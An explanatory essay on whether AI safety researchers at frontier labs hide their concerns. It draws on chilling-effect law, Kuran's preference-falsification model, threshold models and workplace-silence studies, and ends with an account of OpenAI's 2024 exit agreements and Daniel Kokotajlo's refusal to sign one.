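# Chilling effects and preference falsification among AI safety researchers inside labs

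## What chilling effects and preference falsification are

AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence systems fail, how people could misuse them and how to keep them under human control. Many work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They see new systems and test results early, but the company they may need to criticise controls their pay, their access to the systems and much of their professional reputation. Disputed dismissals, restrictive exit contracts and public resignations at these companies have raised the question of whether researchers hide safety concerns.

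A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from speech they are entitled to because they fear punishment or are unsure what is allowed. Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for misrepresenting one's private view in public because of perceived social or material pressure. If a researcher thinks a safety test is flawed but keeps quiet for fear of the consequences, that is a chilling effect. If she tells a meeting that the test looks fine, she is falsifying her preference. The two can be almost the same in a workplace where a product ships unless somebody objects, because silence there counts as assent.

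### The chilling effect

Justice Felix Frankfurter brought the word "chill" into American free-speech law in 1952, in a case about a loyalty oath that Oklahoma required of its public employees. About 13 percent of the US Supreme Court's free-speech cases mention chill, by a rough count in *Chill* (Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky, 2026). Later writers mostly start from *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), in which the legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave the first full account of the idea. He treated chill as a form of deterrence, in which people give up a lawful activity because they fear punishment.

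Uncertainty about what a rule forbids can deter people as effectively as a clear ban. Suppose a researcher has signed an agreement not to disclose "proprietary information" and wants to publish a general criticism of how companies test their models. She believes the article is lawful, but thinks she has a 5 percent chance of losing a dispute over it. If losing would cost her $1 million in equity, the article has an expected cost of $50,000, and she earns little or nothing by writing it. That can be enough to deter her even if her employer never threatens her and the contract never reaches a court.

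Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, considers the deterrence account narrow and empirically weak. Penney argues that Schauer relied on the rational-choice economics that dominated American law schools in the 1970s and left out what social scientists know about conformity. In Penney's account, people under threat mostly speak and act according to the norms around them. Chill therefore produces conforming speech as well as silence, which makes it similar to what Kuran calls preference falsification. If Schauer is right, a lab that releases its staff from a vague contract should hear more criticism, but if Penney is right, the release will have little effect as long as colleagues regard critics as disloyal.

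Legal definitions also tie the concept to the state. Youn (2013) defines a chilling effect as the indirect deterrence of First Amendment speech by government action, and the First Amendment does not bind private employers. A researcher who keeps quiet for fear of a private company has to rely on employment and whistleblower law instead. The term is broader in ordinary use. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to Penney's later book, counts corporate threats and harassment by private persons among the causes of chilling effects, and this broader sense is the one that fits a laboratory.

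A chilling effect is hard to prove because speech that never happened leaves no record. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists complained that army surveillance had inhibited them, and the Supreme Court held that they could not sue over a "subjective" chill without showing a specific objective harm. The Court ruled the same way in 2013 against lawyers and journalists who had stopped holding confidential conversations by telephone for fear of interception. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky object that the self-censorship was itself the harm. In both cases the Court decided only who may sue and left open whether the chill was real. Anyone who studies silence in a company has the same difficulty proving it, without a court's powers to compel evidence.

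### Kuran's model

Kuran set out his theory most fully in the book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). The book defines a person's private preference as what that person would express without social pressures, as quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*. A public preference is what the person conveys to others. Preference falsification means choosing a public preference that differs from the private one.

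In Kuran's account, a person takes the public position with the highest total of three payoffs. Intrinsic utility comes from the outcome that the position helps bring about. Reputational utility comes from how other people treat someone who holds that position publicly. Expressive utility is the satisfaction of saying what one believes, or the relief of not having to pretend.

Most people in a large group gain very little from the effect that speaking up has on the outcome. Suppose a researcher values a delay to a risky product launch at 1,000 points, and her objection would raise the chance of a delay by one in a thousand. The objection's effect on the launch is then worth one point to her. If she would lose ten points in standing, objecting is worthwhile only if she gets more than nine points of satisfaction from being candid. She would also benefit from a delay even if somebody else secured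 it, which gives her a reason to leave the objecting to others.

In an earlier paper on revolutions, Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, drops the outcome from the calculation altogether. Let *x* be a person's private position and *y* the public one, each on a scale from 0 (launch on schedule) to 1 (delay). The person then maximises

V(y) = R(y) + N(y | x),

where R is the reputational payoff and N the payoff from integrity. R rises with the share of people who publicly take the same side, since supporters of a cause reward one another with company and approval. N falls as the distance between *x* and *y* grows, so lying about a strong conviction costs more than lying about a mild one.

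An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a threshold. Let R be twice the share of colleagues on one's side, and let N be one minus the distance between *x* and *y*. If nobody in the laboratory has objected, a researcher who is wholly convinced of the need for delay (*x* = 1) scores 0 + 1 = 1 for objecting and 2 + 0 = 2 for going along, so she goes along. Once a quarter of her colleagues object, both choices score 1.5, and she will object if any more do. A colleague with a milder worry (*x* = 0.6) reaches the same balance at 45 percent, so neither would be the first to object, even though both want a delay.

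The model ignores any effect that one person's stated view has on the outcome. This assumption is the most open to challenge when the model is applied to a company instead of a nation. Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, points out that people in small groups know their speeches and votes may well decide the matter. A safety team may have a dozen members, and its head may be able to delay a launch. Researchers who fear a catastrophe also value the outcome so highly that even a small chance of changing it can matter more to them than their careers. But Rasmusen notes that wanting influence can lead people to hide how extreme their views are as well as to exaggerate them. A researcher may stay moderate in public to keep her say in the next decision. She is then still misrepresenting her views, but more to protect her influence than her reputation.

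### What a lab researcher stands to lose

"Reputation" in the model covers everything that other people can give or withhold, which for a researcher at a frontier developer includes much more than popularity. Equity can make up much of the pay, and employees may wait years for it to vest and longer for a chance to sell it. Research on the largest models requires model access and computing power that few employers can supply, so dismissal can end a researcher's line of work as well as their salary. A foreign researcher whose right to stay depends on the employer's sponsorship may have only a short time to find a new sponsor after losing the job. The field is also small, so a critic's next employer is likely to know the last one, and former managers write references and sit on the panels that review papers and grants.

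These pressures affect some people more than others. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) expected teachers without tenure to wait for more colleagues to join a strike than tenured teachers would. Similarly, a new hire on a sponsored visa would likely wait for more colleagues to speak out than a well-known scientist who has already sold some shares. Reputation can also discourage researchers from defending their employer. Those whose friends and future collaborators belong to the wider AI safety community may lose standing there by doing so, or by sounding too relaxed about risk.

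### Ten worried researchers

Suppose ten researchers at one company all privately believe that a coming model is unsafe to release. Each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must speak before they will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks first. That is enough for the colleague with threshold 1 to speak, those two are enough for the colleague with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

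If the second researcher's threshold rises from 1 to 2, perhaps because she has just taken out a mortgage, the thresholds become 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, and their average rises from 4.5 to 4.6. The first researcher still speaks, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak first. The company has one critic and nine apparently contented researchers, although the private opinions of all ten have not changed.

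Granovetter's original example compares two nearly identical crowds of 100 people. In one, everyone riots, and in the other, only one person does. He imagined newspapers describing the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker watched by solid citizens. He concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Silence from nine colleagues is therefore weak evidence that they are content, and ten colleagues who speak out in quick succession may not have changed their minds recently.

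The silent nine may also mislead each other. If each takes the others' silence for agreement with the company, the group is in a state of pluralistic ignorance, in which most members privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. Kuran's *Now out of Never* applied this reasoning to the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989. People there had hidden their dislike of their governments, which misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising.

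Pluralistic ignorance and fear need different remedies. An anonymous survey showing that all ten researchers were worried would correct their mistaken belief about one another, and some might then speak, expecting others to join. A researcher who already knows what her colleagues think, but still does not want to be the second person the company notices, would learn nothing from it. In Kuran's account, news that many people are hiding their views can start a cascade when enough of them are close to their thresholds, but no change in expectations will start one if the penalties are too heavy or there is too little private discontent.

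Whether a first objection encourages others to speak up also depends on who hears about it. A concern that a researcher raises confidentially with a manager may be well founded and may even succeed, but colleagues who never learn of it cannot count it towards the number of objectors they need to see before speaking up themselves. Dividing sensitive projects among closed teams, which companies do for ordinary security reasons, makes it more likely that colleagues will not learn of a concern.

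The cascade stalls partly because the model assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated Granovetter's model with a little randomness in each decision, so that people sometimes act before their threshold is reached or fail to act afterward. Under one of their settings, when participation is ten percentage points below a person's threshold, that person still has about a 12 percent chance of acting in each round. These deviations can carry a cascade across a small gap in thresholds, and they made outcomes much less sensitive to the exact mix of people. The effect was stronger in larger groups, so it is less reassuring for a team of ten. The simulated people could also drop out again without consequences, unlike an employee who has publicly accused her employer.

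### Four explanations of the same silence

If nobody at a lab criticises a launch, the staff may be afraid to. They may also agree with the launch or be keeping legitimate secrets, or the critics may have left. An outsider sees the same silence in each case, and more than one explanation can be true at once.

Falsified agreement should show up as a gap between what people say under their own names and what they say when nobody can identify them. Kuran's standard for a private preference is the position a person would take in a secret ballot. Anonymous surveys come close if staff trust them, but members of a team of twelve may reasonably doubt that their answers are anonymous. A second test is whether people speak differently when the pressure changes. If researchers grow more critical soon after a company cancels a restrictive contract, or after they have sold their shares, the pressure was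 probably suppressing criticism. Notes and messages from the time are better evidence than later recollections, because once criticism becomes respectable, people have a reason to claim that they had doubts all along.

Public criticism needs the same scrutiny as public assent. Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, observes that someone who joins a riot may not want a change of government and may simply think it dangerous not to join. A researcher who signs a warning because all her friends have signed it could also be falsifying her preferences.

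If agreement is sincere, named and anonymous answers should match, and people should keep their views after they leave and have nothing more to fear. A fair amount of agreement probably is sincere, because people who think a company reckless are less likely to apply, and those who join see safeguards that outsiders do not and learn from colleagues. Rasmusen objects that Kuran gives too little room to people who follow others because they trust their judgement. In Solomon Asch's line-length experiments, which Kuran cites, 32 percent of the subjects repeated an obviously wrong answer given first by planted participants. That figure alone does not show how many doubted their own eyes and how many disliked standing out.

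Over time, pressure can also produce sincere agreement. In The New Republic's review of *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes Kuran's explanation that people may give up a belief because it is distressing to hold one that everyone around them finds foolish. Arguments that nobody voices eventually stop occurring to anyone. An anonymous survey would find no hidden dissent by then, and only a record of the same people's views over several years could reveal the change. Sunstein doubts that the private view is always the true one, since other people shape it too, and what someone is willing to defend in public may be the more considered opinion.

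Legitimate confidentiality should keep researchers quiet about fewer things than a chilling effect does. Companies have good reason to protect model designs, security weaknesses and customers' data, and a safety researcher may think that publishing a dangerous finding would do harm. Someone who keeps quiet for these reasons should still argue freely inside the company, discuss risks outside it in general terms, and withhold good news as well as bad. A confidentiality agreement covers both favorable and unfavorable information, whereas a non-disparagement clause forbids only criticism, even when it is based on public facts. If employees may praise unpublished safety work but may not criticize it, confidentiality is a poor explanation for their silence. Minutes and internal messages would be the most useful evidence for telling the two apart, but outsiders rarely see them.

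The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examines the departure of dissenters. Members of a declining organisation can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain to someone able to put things right, which he called voice. The two interfere with each other because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they take their complaints with them. Suppose six of ten researchers are worried and four of the six resign. A survey would find 60 percent worried before the resignations and 33 percent afterwards, even if everyone answered honestly and nobody changed their mind. To detect this, an investigator has to follow the same individuals over time and check whether those who left had raised more concerns than those who stayed.

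Researchers who leave can speak in public unless a contract stops them, as the exit agreements that OpenAI used until May 2024 threatened to do. Their absence can still change what their former colleagues say inside the company. In the first group of ten, where everyone eventually spoke, the researcher with threshold 0 is the most ready to quarrel with the company and may well be the first to resign. The remaining nine would then have thresholds from 1 to 9, and none of them would speak.

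## What studies of silence at work have found

Claims about chilling effects often rest on weak evidence, as the legal scholar Leslie Kendrick argued in *Speech, Intent, and the Chilling Effect* (2013). To know how much a rule chills speech, one has to know how much people would have said without it, and justifying a remedy also requires knowing how much of that speech it would restore. Kendrick complained that the US Supreme Court had built free-speech doctrine on guesses about both. The same complaint applies to writers who conclude from a harsh contract or a dismissal alone that staff at AI companies are hiding what they think.

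A convincing study would compare people who fear punishment with similar people who fear it less, and measure what each group says. Few studies do all of this. Economists who study employment contracts have come closest.

### Laws that narrowed confidentiality agreements

On Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees rate their employers, ratings are higher in industries where non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) are common. This may be because the agreements protect trade secrets that make companies richer and better to work for, or because they stop unhappy people from complaining. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) used changes in state law to distinguish between the two explanations.

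California and New Jersey in 2019, and Illinois in 2020, barred employers from using NDAs to conceal unlawful conduct at work, though New Jersey's law covers only discrimination, harassment and retaliation. The laws left trade secrets protected, so ratings should have dropped if NDAs were silencing critics, but changed little if NDAs raise ratings only by protecting secrets.

The economists used 3.65 million reviews from January 2015 to June 2021. They first compared ratings in each state before and after its law took effect. Because the same states had passed other measures against harassment at about that time, they then compared industries where many workers sign NDAs with industries where few do, within the same state. Finally, they subtracted the equivalent difference in states without such a law to remove nationwide trends in particular industries. In their data from 33,000 workers,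 the share who had signed an NDA ranged from 41 percent in construction to 70 percent in professional, scientific and technical services.

In an industry with 60 percent coverage, the average rating fell by 0.16 stars, or nearly 5 percent, and one-star reviews became 16 percent more common. Reviewers wrote about 8 percent more under "cons" and no more under "pros". Mentions of harassment, bullying and similar conduct rose by 22 percent, although fewer than one review in fifty contained any. Among reviewers who gave three stars or fewer, the share who hid their job titles fell by 23 percent, which is consistent with less fear of retaliation. The final version, *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026), puts the fall in ratings at about 6 percent. A summary from the Upjohn Institute, where Sojourner works, *How broad non-disclosure agreements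 leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), attributes most of the fall to firms that already had low ratings.

The lower ratings seem unlikely to reflect worse workplaces, since a law that exposes misconduct should discourage it. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that workplace safety improved after states limited NDAs. In a separate check using the business press, *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that firms affected by such laws received more news coverage than other firms did, and that the coverage became more negative.

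These studies meet much of Kendrick's objection because they have a comparison group and measure real behaviour. However, Sockin and his co-authors knew only how common NDAs were in a reviewer's industry, not whether that reviewer had signed one. Each law also protected workers against retaliation, so the effect of the weaker contracts cannot be isolated. Complaints to federal agencies rose less clearly than negative reviews. Sexual harassment charges rose by 26 percent, but the estimated 43 percent rise in safety inspections prompted by complaints was statistically indistinguishable from zero and overlapped with the pandemic.

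The laws also followed the #MeToo movement, when the press was running many stories about NDAs. Allowing for that coverage cut the estimated effect on ratings by a fifth. People had probably kept quiet partly because of what they believed about their contracts, and publicity can change those beliefs even where the law stays the same.

### Being watched

Employers can often read what their staff write on company systems, and a researcher may hold back because somebody might be looking. The best-known evidence concerns government surveillance. Penney (2016) compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, including "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban" (The Washington Times, 2016), before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the US National Security Agency's online monitoring programs. Views fell by nearly 30 percent, and by more for topics that survey respondents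 considered especially private, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016).

Fear would produce a larger fall for private topics, and a general loss of interest in terrorism is a less likely explanation. But page views are totals, so they cannot show who stopped reading or why. News about wars and attacks also raises and lowers this traffic. Because everyone learned of the monitoring at once, the only available comparison is with other topics, not other people.

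The communication scholar Elizabeth Stoycheff avoided that difficulty with an experiment. Her 2016 paper, *Under Surveillance*, tested whether awareness of surveillance makes people less willing to voice a minority opinion online. According to Motherboard, she divided 255 people into groups and showed them different messages about government surveillance. Everyone then responded to the same fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State.

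Most participants supported or tolerated surveillance. Elektor Magazine's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports that when these people believed the government was watching, they were more willing to speak if they thought most others agreed with them and less willing if they thought they were in the minority. The result fits Penney's later argument that chilling effects produce conformity as well as silence. In a lab where worried researchers believed that most colleagues favoured a launch, monitoring would make them less willing to speak, though it might make them more willing if they knew they were the majority.

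Random assignment is a strength of Stoycheff's study. But Stoycheff measured how willing people said they were to comment on an invented post, and the sample of 255 people is small once divided by message, attitude and perceived majority.

### What employees keep from their managers

Organisational researchers have mostly studied silence at work by asking employees about it directly. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 people, many of them in professional fields such as consulting and financial services, and 85 percent recalled feeling unable to raise an important issue with their superiors at least once. They avoided subjects including a colleague's or manager's competence, problems in how the organisation ran, pay, and ethical questions.

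About 30 percent gave fear of a bad label, such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", as a reason for staying silent. Fewer mentioned outright punishment. About a quarter thought that speaking would make no difference. This is a separate problem from a chilling effect, because a guarantee against dismissal doesn't help a researcher who expects her manager to hear her concern and do nothing about it.

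The sample was small and not random, and the interviews had no comparison group. Anyone who has worked for several years could easily meet the threshold of "at least one occasion." The interviews are useful mainly for the reasons people gave, which suggest that an investigator who looks only for threats and firings will miss much of the silence.

Some of it may even predate the current job. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, proposed that people bring unspoken rules about when speaking is risky with them from earlier experience. Across four linked studies, which began with interviews at a multinational company, they identified five such beliefs:

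- The boss will take criticism of a project as personal criticism.
- One needs solid data or a solution before raising a problem.
- One should not go over the boss's head.
- One should not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages careers.

Employees who held these beliefs more strongly also reported more silence, and the beliefs helped predict silence even after accounting for the usual measures of personality and working environment. But the same people reported both their beliefs and their silence, so employees who had kept quiet could have adopted the beliefs afterwards to justify it. If Detert and Edmondson are right, a supportive manager will not be enough to make a new employee candid. The rule about solid data would be particularly restrictive in AI safety, where many worries concern systems that nobody has built yet.

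*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17 percent of the frauds, a larger share than the Securities and Exchange Commission did. Of the employees named in the case records, 82 percent alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their responsibilities.

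That figure comes from a few dozen people at most, and it relies on their version of events, which their employers often contested. The study also covers only cases that became public, so it leaves out any employee whose manager listened and quietly corrected the accounts. It gives a good idea of what people who expose a large fraud under their own names tend to experience, but it does not measure how many others saw fraud and kept quiet.

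Larger surveys cover more ordinary complaints. For *Ethics at Work* (2024), the Institute of Business Ethics surveyed about 12,000 employees in 16 countries. Roughly a quarter had been aware of misconduct at work in the previous year, and nearly two thirds of those had spoken up. Of those who spoke up, 46 percent said they had faced retaliation or another personal disadvantage. Those who kept quiet cited the risk to their jobs about as often as doubt that anyone would act.

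Retaliation is hard to measure with surveys because respondents decide what counts. In surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US association, the share of American employees who reported retaliation after raising a concern rose from 22 percent in 2013 to 44 percent in 2017 and 79 percent in 2020. Changes in the questions and the samples probably explain much of the rise, since actual retaliation is very unlikely to have nearly quadrupled in seven years. The surveys are better evidence that retaliation is common than of its exact rate. Most people who saw misconduct also reported it, which accounts of workplace silence tend to omit.

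### Misjudging what others think

People can also keep quiet because they misjudge what others think. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 young married men in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same neighbourhood. In private, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. On average, the men guessed that only about 63 percent of the others in the room agreed. This is a mild form of pluralistic ignorance, since most of the men still expected a majority to agree.

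The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their group and offered all of them a choice between a gift card and a job-matching service for their wives. About 32 percent of the informed men chose the service, compared with 23 percent of the others. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other men's wives, though the researchers found no clear increase in the wives' employment.

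The researchers measured the effect of the remedy, which is the evidence Kendrick found most often missing. They corrected the men's belief simply by counting their answers and reading out a number, and this changed what some of them did within minutes. About two thirds of the informed men still chose the gift card, whether from lack of interest, attachment to custom or continued worry about what people would say.

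### The list experiment

The Riyadh study relied on men answering honestly in private, but employees who distrust an anonymous survey may not do so. A list experiment lets researchers estimate how common a sensitive opinion is in a group without any individual admitting to it.

Suppose a laboratory randomly splits its staff in half. One half reads four harmless statements, such as "I have too many meetings" and "I would recommend the canteen", and each person reports only how many they agree with. The other half does the same with those four statements plus a fifth: "We release models before we understand their risks." An answer of "three" doesn't reveal whether that person agreed with the fifth statement.

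If the first half averages 2.1 and the second 2.5, the additional statement must account for the difference of 0.4, which implies that 40 percent of staff agree with it. If only 25 percent say so when asked directly, the other 15 percent, or three of every eight people who agree, are hiding their view.

The calculation requires that people count honestly and that adding the fifth statement does not change how they count the other four. Anyone who answers "five" reveals that they agree with the fifth statement, so the four harmless statements should include some that few people would accept together. The direct question also needs to go to comparable staff in the same period.

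Sample size is a greater obstacle for laboratories. The harmless statements protect people by adding noise, which only a large sample can average out. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 1, a typical spread for a short list, the margin of error with 1,000 people in each half is about 9 percentage points. With 60 people in each half it is about 36 points, so an estimate of 40 percent could reflect a true share anywhere from 4 to 76 percent. A company with several thousand employees could run a useful list experiment across its whole staff, but not within its safety team alone.

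Even a gap of 15 points would be large for a list experiment. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) reviewed three decades of list experiments and found that the bias in direct answers was typically under 10 points. Most of those experiments concerned political and social attitudes and did not involve an employer.

### Surveys of people who work on AI

Nobody appears to have published a list experiment among staff at AI laboratories. The most relevant direct survey comes from Coventry University and the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees. The survey is open to anyone at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta, and it asks about awareness of possible concerns, barriers to speaking up and the channels for disclosure. AIWI plans to publish a report.

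This population is hard to survey. Respondents need not name their employer, and the organisers do not record IP addresses. To filter out impostors, they include trivial questions that only someone inside these companies should be able to answer. They have little control over who takes part. People with a grievance have more reason to respond, while the most frightened may stay away, and these two biases push the result in opposite directions. A random sample would need the companies' cooperation, which might make staff trust the survey less.

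*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported a Movchan Agency survey in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42 percent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity or vesting.

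The survey's 82 percent figure covers more than silence about safety. The question included concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so a respondent who once let an inflated benchmark score pass would count. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than safety researchers at frontier developers. Taken at face value, the survey suggests that AI workers keep quiet about as often as other people do, since Milliken and her colleagues found a rate of 85 percent among ordinary professionals more than twenty years earlier. The reasons AI workers gave are more distinctive, because equity and blacklists did not feature prominently in the 2003 interviews, but respondents may have chosen these reasons from a list.

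Interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations suggest that engineers stay silent partly from fear and partly because they think speaking up is futile. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes engineers who could easily identify problems such as unfair automated decisions and name the safeguards they wanted, but lacked the authority to introduce them. The lead researcher, Alessia Vlasceanu, said that they worked in organisations "where raising concerns costs you professionally" and where careful ethical work went unrewarded. The team plans a larger survey to test these findings. The Institute for Classical Dialogue has also asked junior staff at independent safety organisations such as METR and Apollo about self-censorship. Those organisations have their own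 hierarchies but do not sell frontier models, so they could eventually be compared with the laboratories.

### How much carries over to AI laboratories

None of the stronger studies sampled people who earn as much as frontier AI researchers or can change jobs as easily. Savings and outside offers could make speaking up less risky for a researcher than for a warehouse worker, but the researcher may also have more equity to lose. High pay could therefore make speaking up easier for some researchers and harder for others.

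The finding on contracts probably applies to AI safety researchers in direction. Sockin and colleagues found no clear differences in the effect between current and former employees, men and women, or small and large firms, so their results give no sign that broad NDAs silence only the most vulnerable. The 5 percent figure does not apply to safety researchers. Glassdoor reviewers are anonymous among millions, but only a handful of people could describe a flaw in an unreleased model, so researchers have more to fear from a contract. Much of what worries them is also legal, unlike the conduct the state laws covered.

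A dispute at Google DeepMind in late 2026 shows that a contract can matter even when the company says it does not want to use it. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which draws on The Washington Post, staff petitioned for the removal of a non-disparagement clause that continues to apply after they leave. Google told the Post that it did not plan to enforce the agreement against former employees and had always encouraged open dialogue about safety. It had begun to drop the clause from new contracts but had not changed the old ones. One anonymous employee concluded that an unenforceable clause could only be meant to intimidate people. The Glassdoor evidence gives that worry some support, because publicity about NDAs, as well as the laws themselves, seems to have affected what people wrote. However, the staff who petitioned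 were not silent, at least inside the company.

The interview research on professionals may apply best to AI labs, despite its weaker design. Many of those interviewed were educated and employable, and they most feared a reputation for being difficult. A high salary does not remove that fear, especially in a small field. Evidence from fraud cases applies less well, because most safety disagreements are about uncertain risks, and a researcher who questions a test in a meeting is not accusing her managers of a crime. The 82 percent figure is more relevant to someone who takes an allegation of wrongdoing to a regulator or the press.

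No one yet knows whether AI researchers misjudge their colleagues' views as the men in Riyadh did. A laboratory could find out by anonymously asking staff whether they think a planned launch is safe and what share of their colleagues they think would agree. Publishing the answers might change less than it did in Riyadh, because researchers could lose their jobs for speaking up, while the men in Riyadh risked their neighbours' disapproval.

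## OpenAI's exit agreements and vested equity

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and warned that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed this in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024), and former employees gave her hundreds of pages of contracts and emails. OpenAI withdrew the threat within a week of her first article, which raises the question of whether former staff then became more outspoken.

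### How the agreements worked

People in the technology industry generally treat vested equity, the part they have earned so far, as wages already paid. However, OpenAI's equity documents gave departing employees 60 days to sign a "general release" and allowed the company to cancel their vested units if they did not.

A general release is normally a promise not to sue a former employer. OpenAI's version also had a non-disparagement clause with no end date and a confidentiality clause covering the agreement itself. According to Piper, former employees would break the agreement merely by acknowledging that it existed, and anyone who broke it could lose the same equity as someone who refused to sign.

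On joining, employees committed to signing a release later, but they saw its full terms only when they left. In return for signing, they received only the equity they had already earned. The secrecy of the terms also kept their former colleagues from learning what they would be asked to sign, and outsiders could not tell a satisfied former employee from one who had promised to keep quiet.

OpenAI gave departing employees little time to get advice. In two cases examined in a second Vox article by Piper, the exit documents expired after seven days, although the equity documents allowed 60. One employee asked for an extra week and a second asked for two. A company representative told the second employee that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to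 take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI could also stop people from selling their units. Because the company was private, staff could sell only in tender offers, which are sales to investors that the company organises. One former employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new documents, which said that anyone who did not sign would be unable to take part in future tender offers. The equity documents gave the company full discretion over who could sell and let it reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero.

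A former employee who is barred from selling equity still owns it, so OpenAI could have excluded a critic from every sale and still truthfully said that it had cancelled nothing. When Vox asked whether it had used or planned to use this tactic, OpenAI replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. OpenAI did not say whether people who refused to sign the exit agreement could sell.

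Even former staff in good standing could depend on the company for years to sell their equity. In at least two tender offers, each former employee could sell no more than $2 million, while each current employee could sell up to $10 million, according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio. OpenAI aimed to hold about one offer a year. Someone who left with $6 million in units would have needed three offers to sell them all under the $2 million limit, and would have had a reason to stay on good terms with the company until the last one.

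### Kokotajlo's refusal and the release

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and worked on forecasts of AI progress. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He refused to sign the exit agreement. His vested equity, which made up most of what he owned, was worth about $1.7 million by his own account in a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald, or about $2 million according to TIME.

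Kokotajlo had accepted a duty of confidentiality when he joined OpenAI, and it continued after he left. His refusal to sign the exit agreement preserved his right to criticise the company but gave him no right to disclose its secrets. At the time, he said he was not yet sure what he wanted to say.

Piper's first article appeared on 17 May, days after the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems. After publication, OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company said this was a change of policy as they understood it. When Piper asked whether the policy had changed, OpenAI's spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

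Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised publicly the next day. He confirmed that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", said that the company had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

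The documents Vox published on 22 May make these accounts harder to accept. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the papers that set up the holding company for the equity, including the clauses on cancellation and sales. In a letter they both signed, Kwon and the company's head of personnel had told departing staff to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. When Vox asked how the clauses could have entered the papers without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly, and Kwon apologised for the distress the matter had caused.

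Altman's signature proves that he approved the documents, but not that he read every clause. Chief executives often sign long legal papers on their lawyers' advice, so he may not have known about the threat. It is much harder to believe that the company as a whole did not know, because its staff cited the threat in emails to departing employees that spring and Kwon stated it plainly in his own letter.

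OpenAI then said that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the promise was mutual. The exception probably covered a few senior people who had negotiated promises from the company in return. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees. In a memo on 23 May, OpenAI also told former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. This promise protected Kokotajlo's equity too, so 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him in 2025, describes him as having risked millions of dollars rather than lost them.

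The memo did not immediately free everyone to speak. In some versions, OpenAI said only that it did not "intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than a signed contract ending it. One former employee noticed that the memo lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on revealing the agreement, and said nothing publicly until the company had given written permission.

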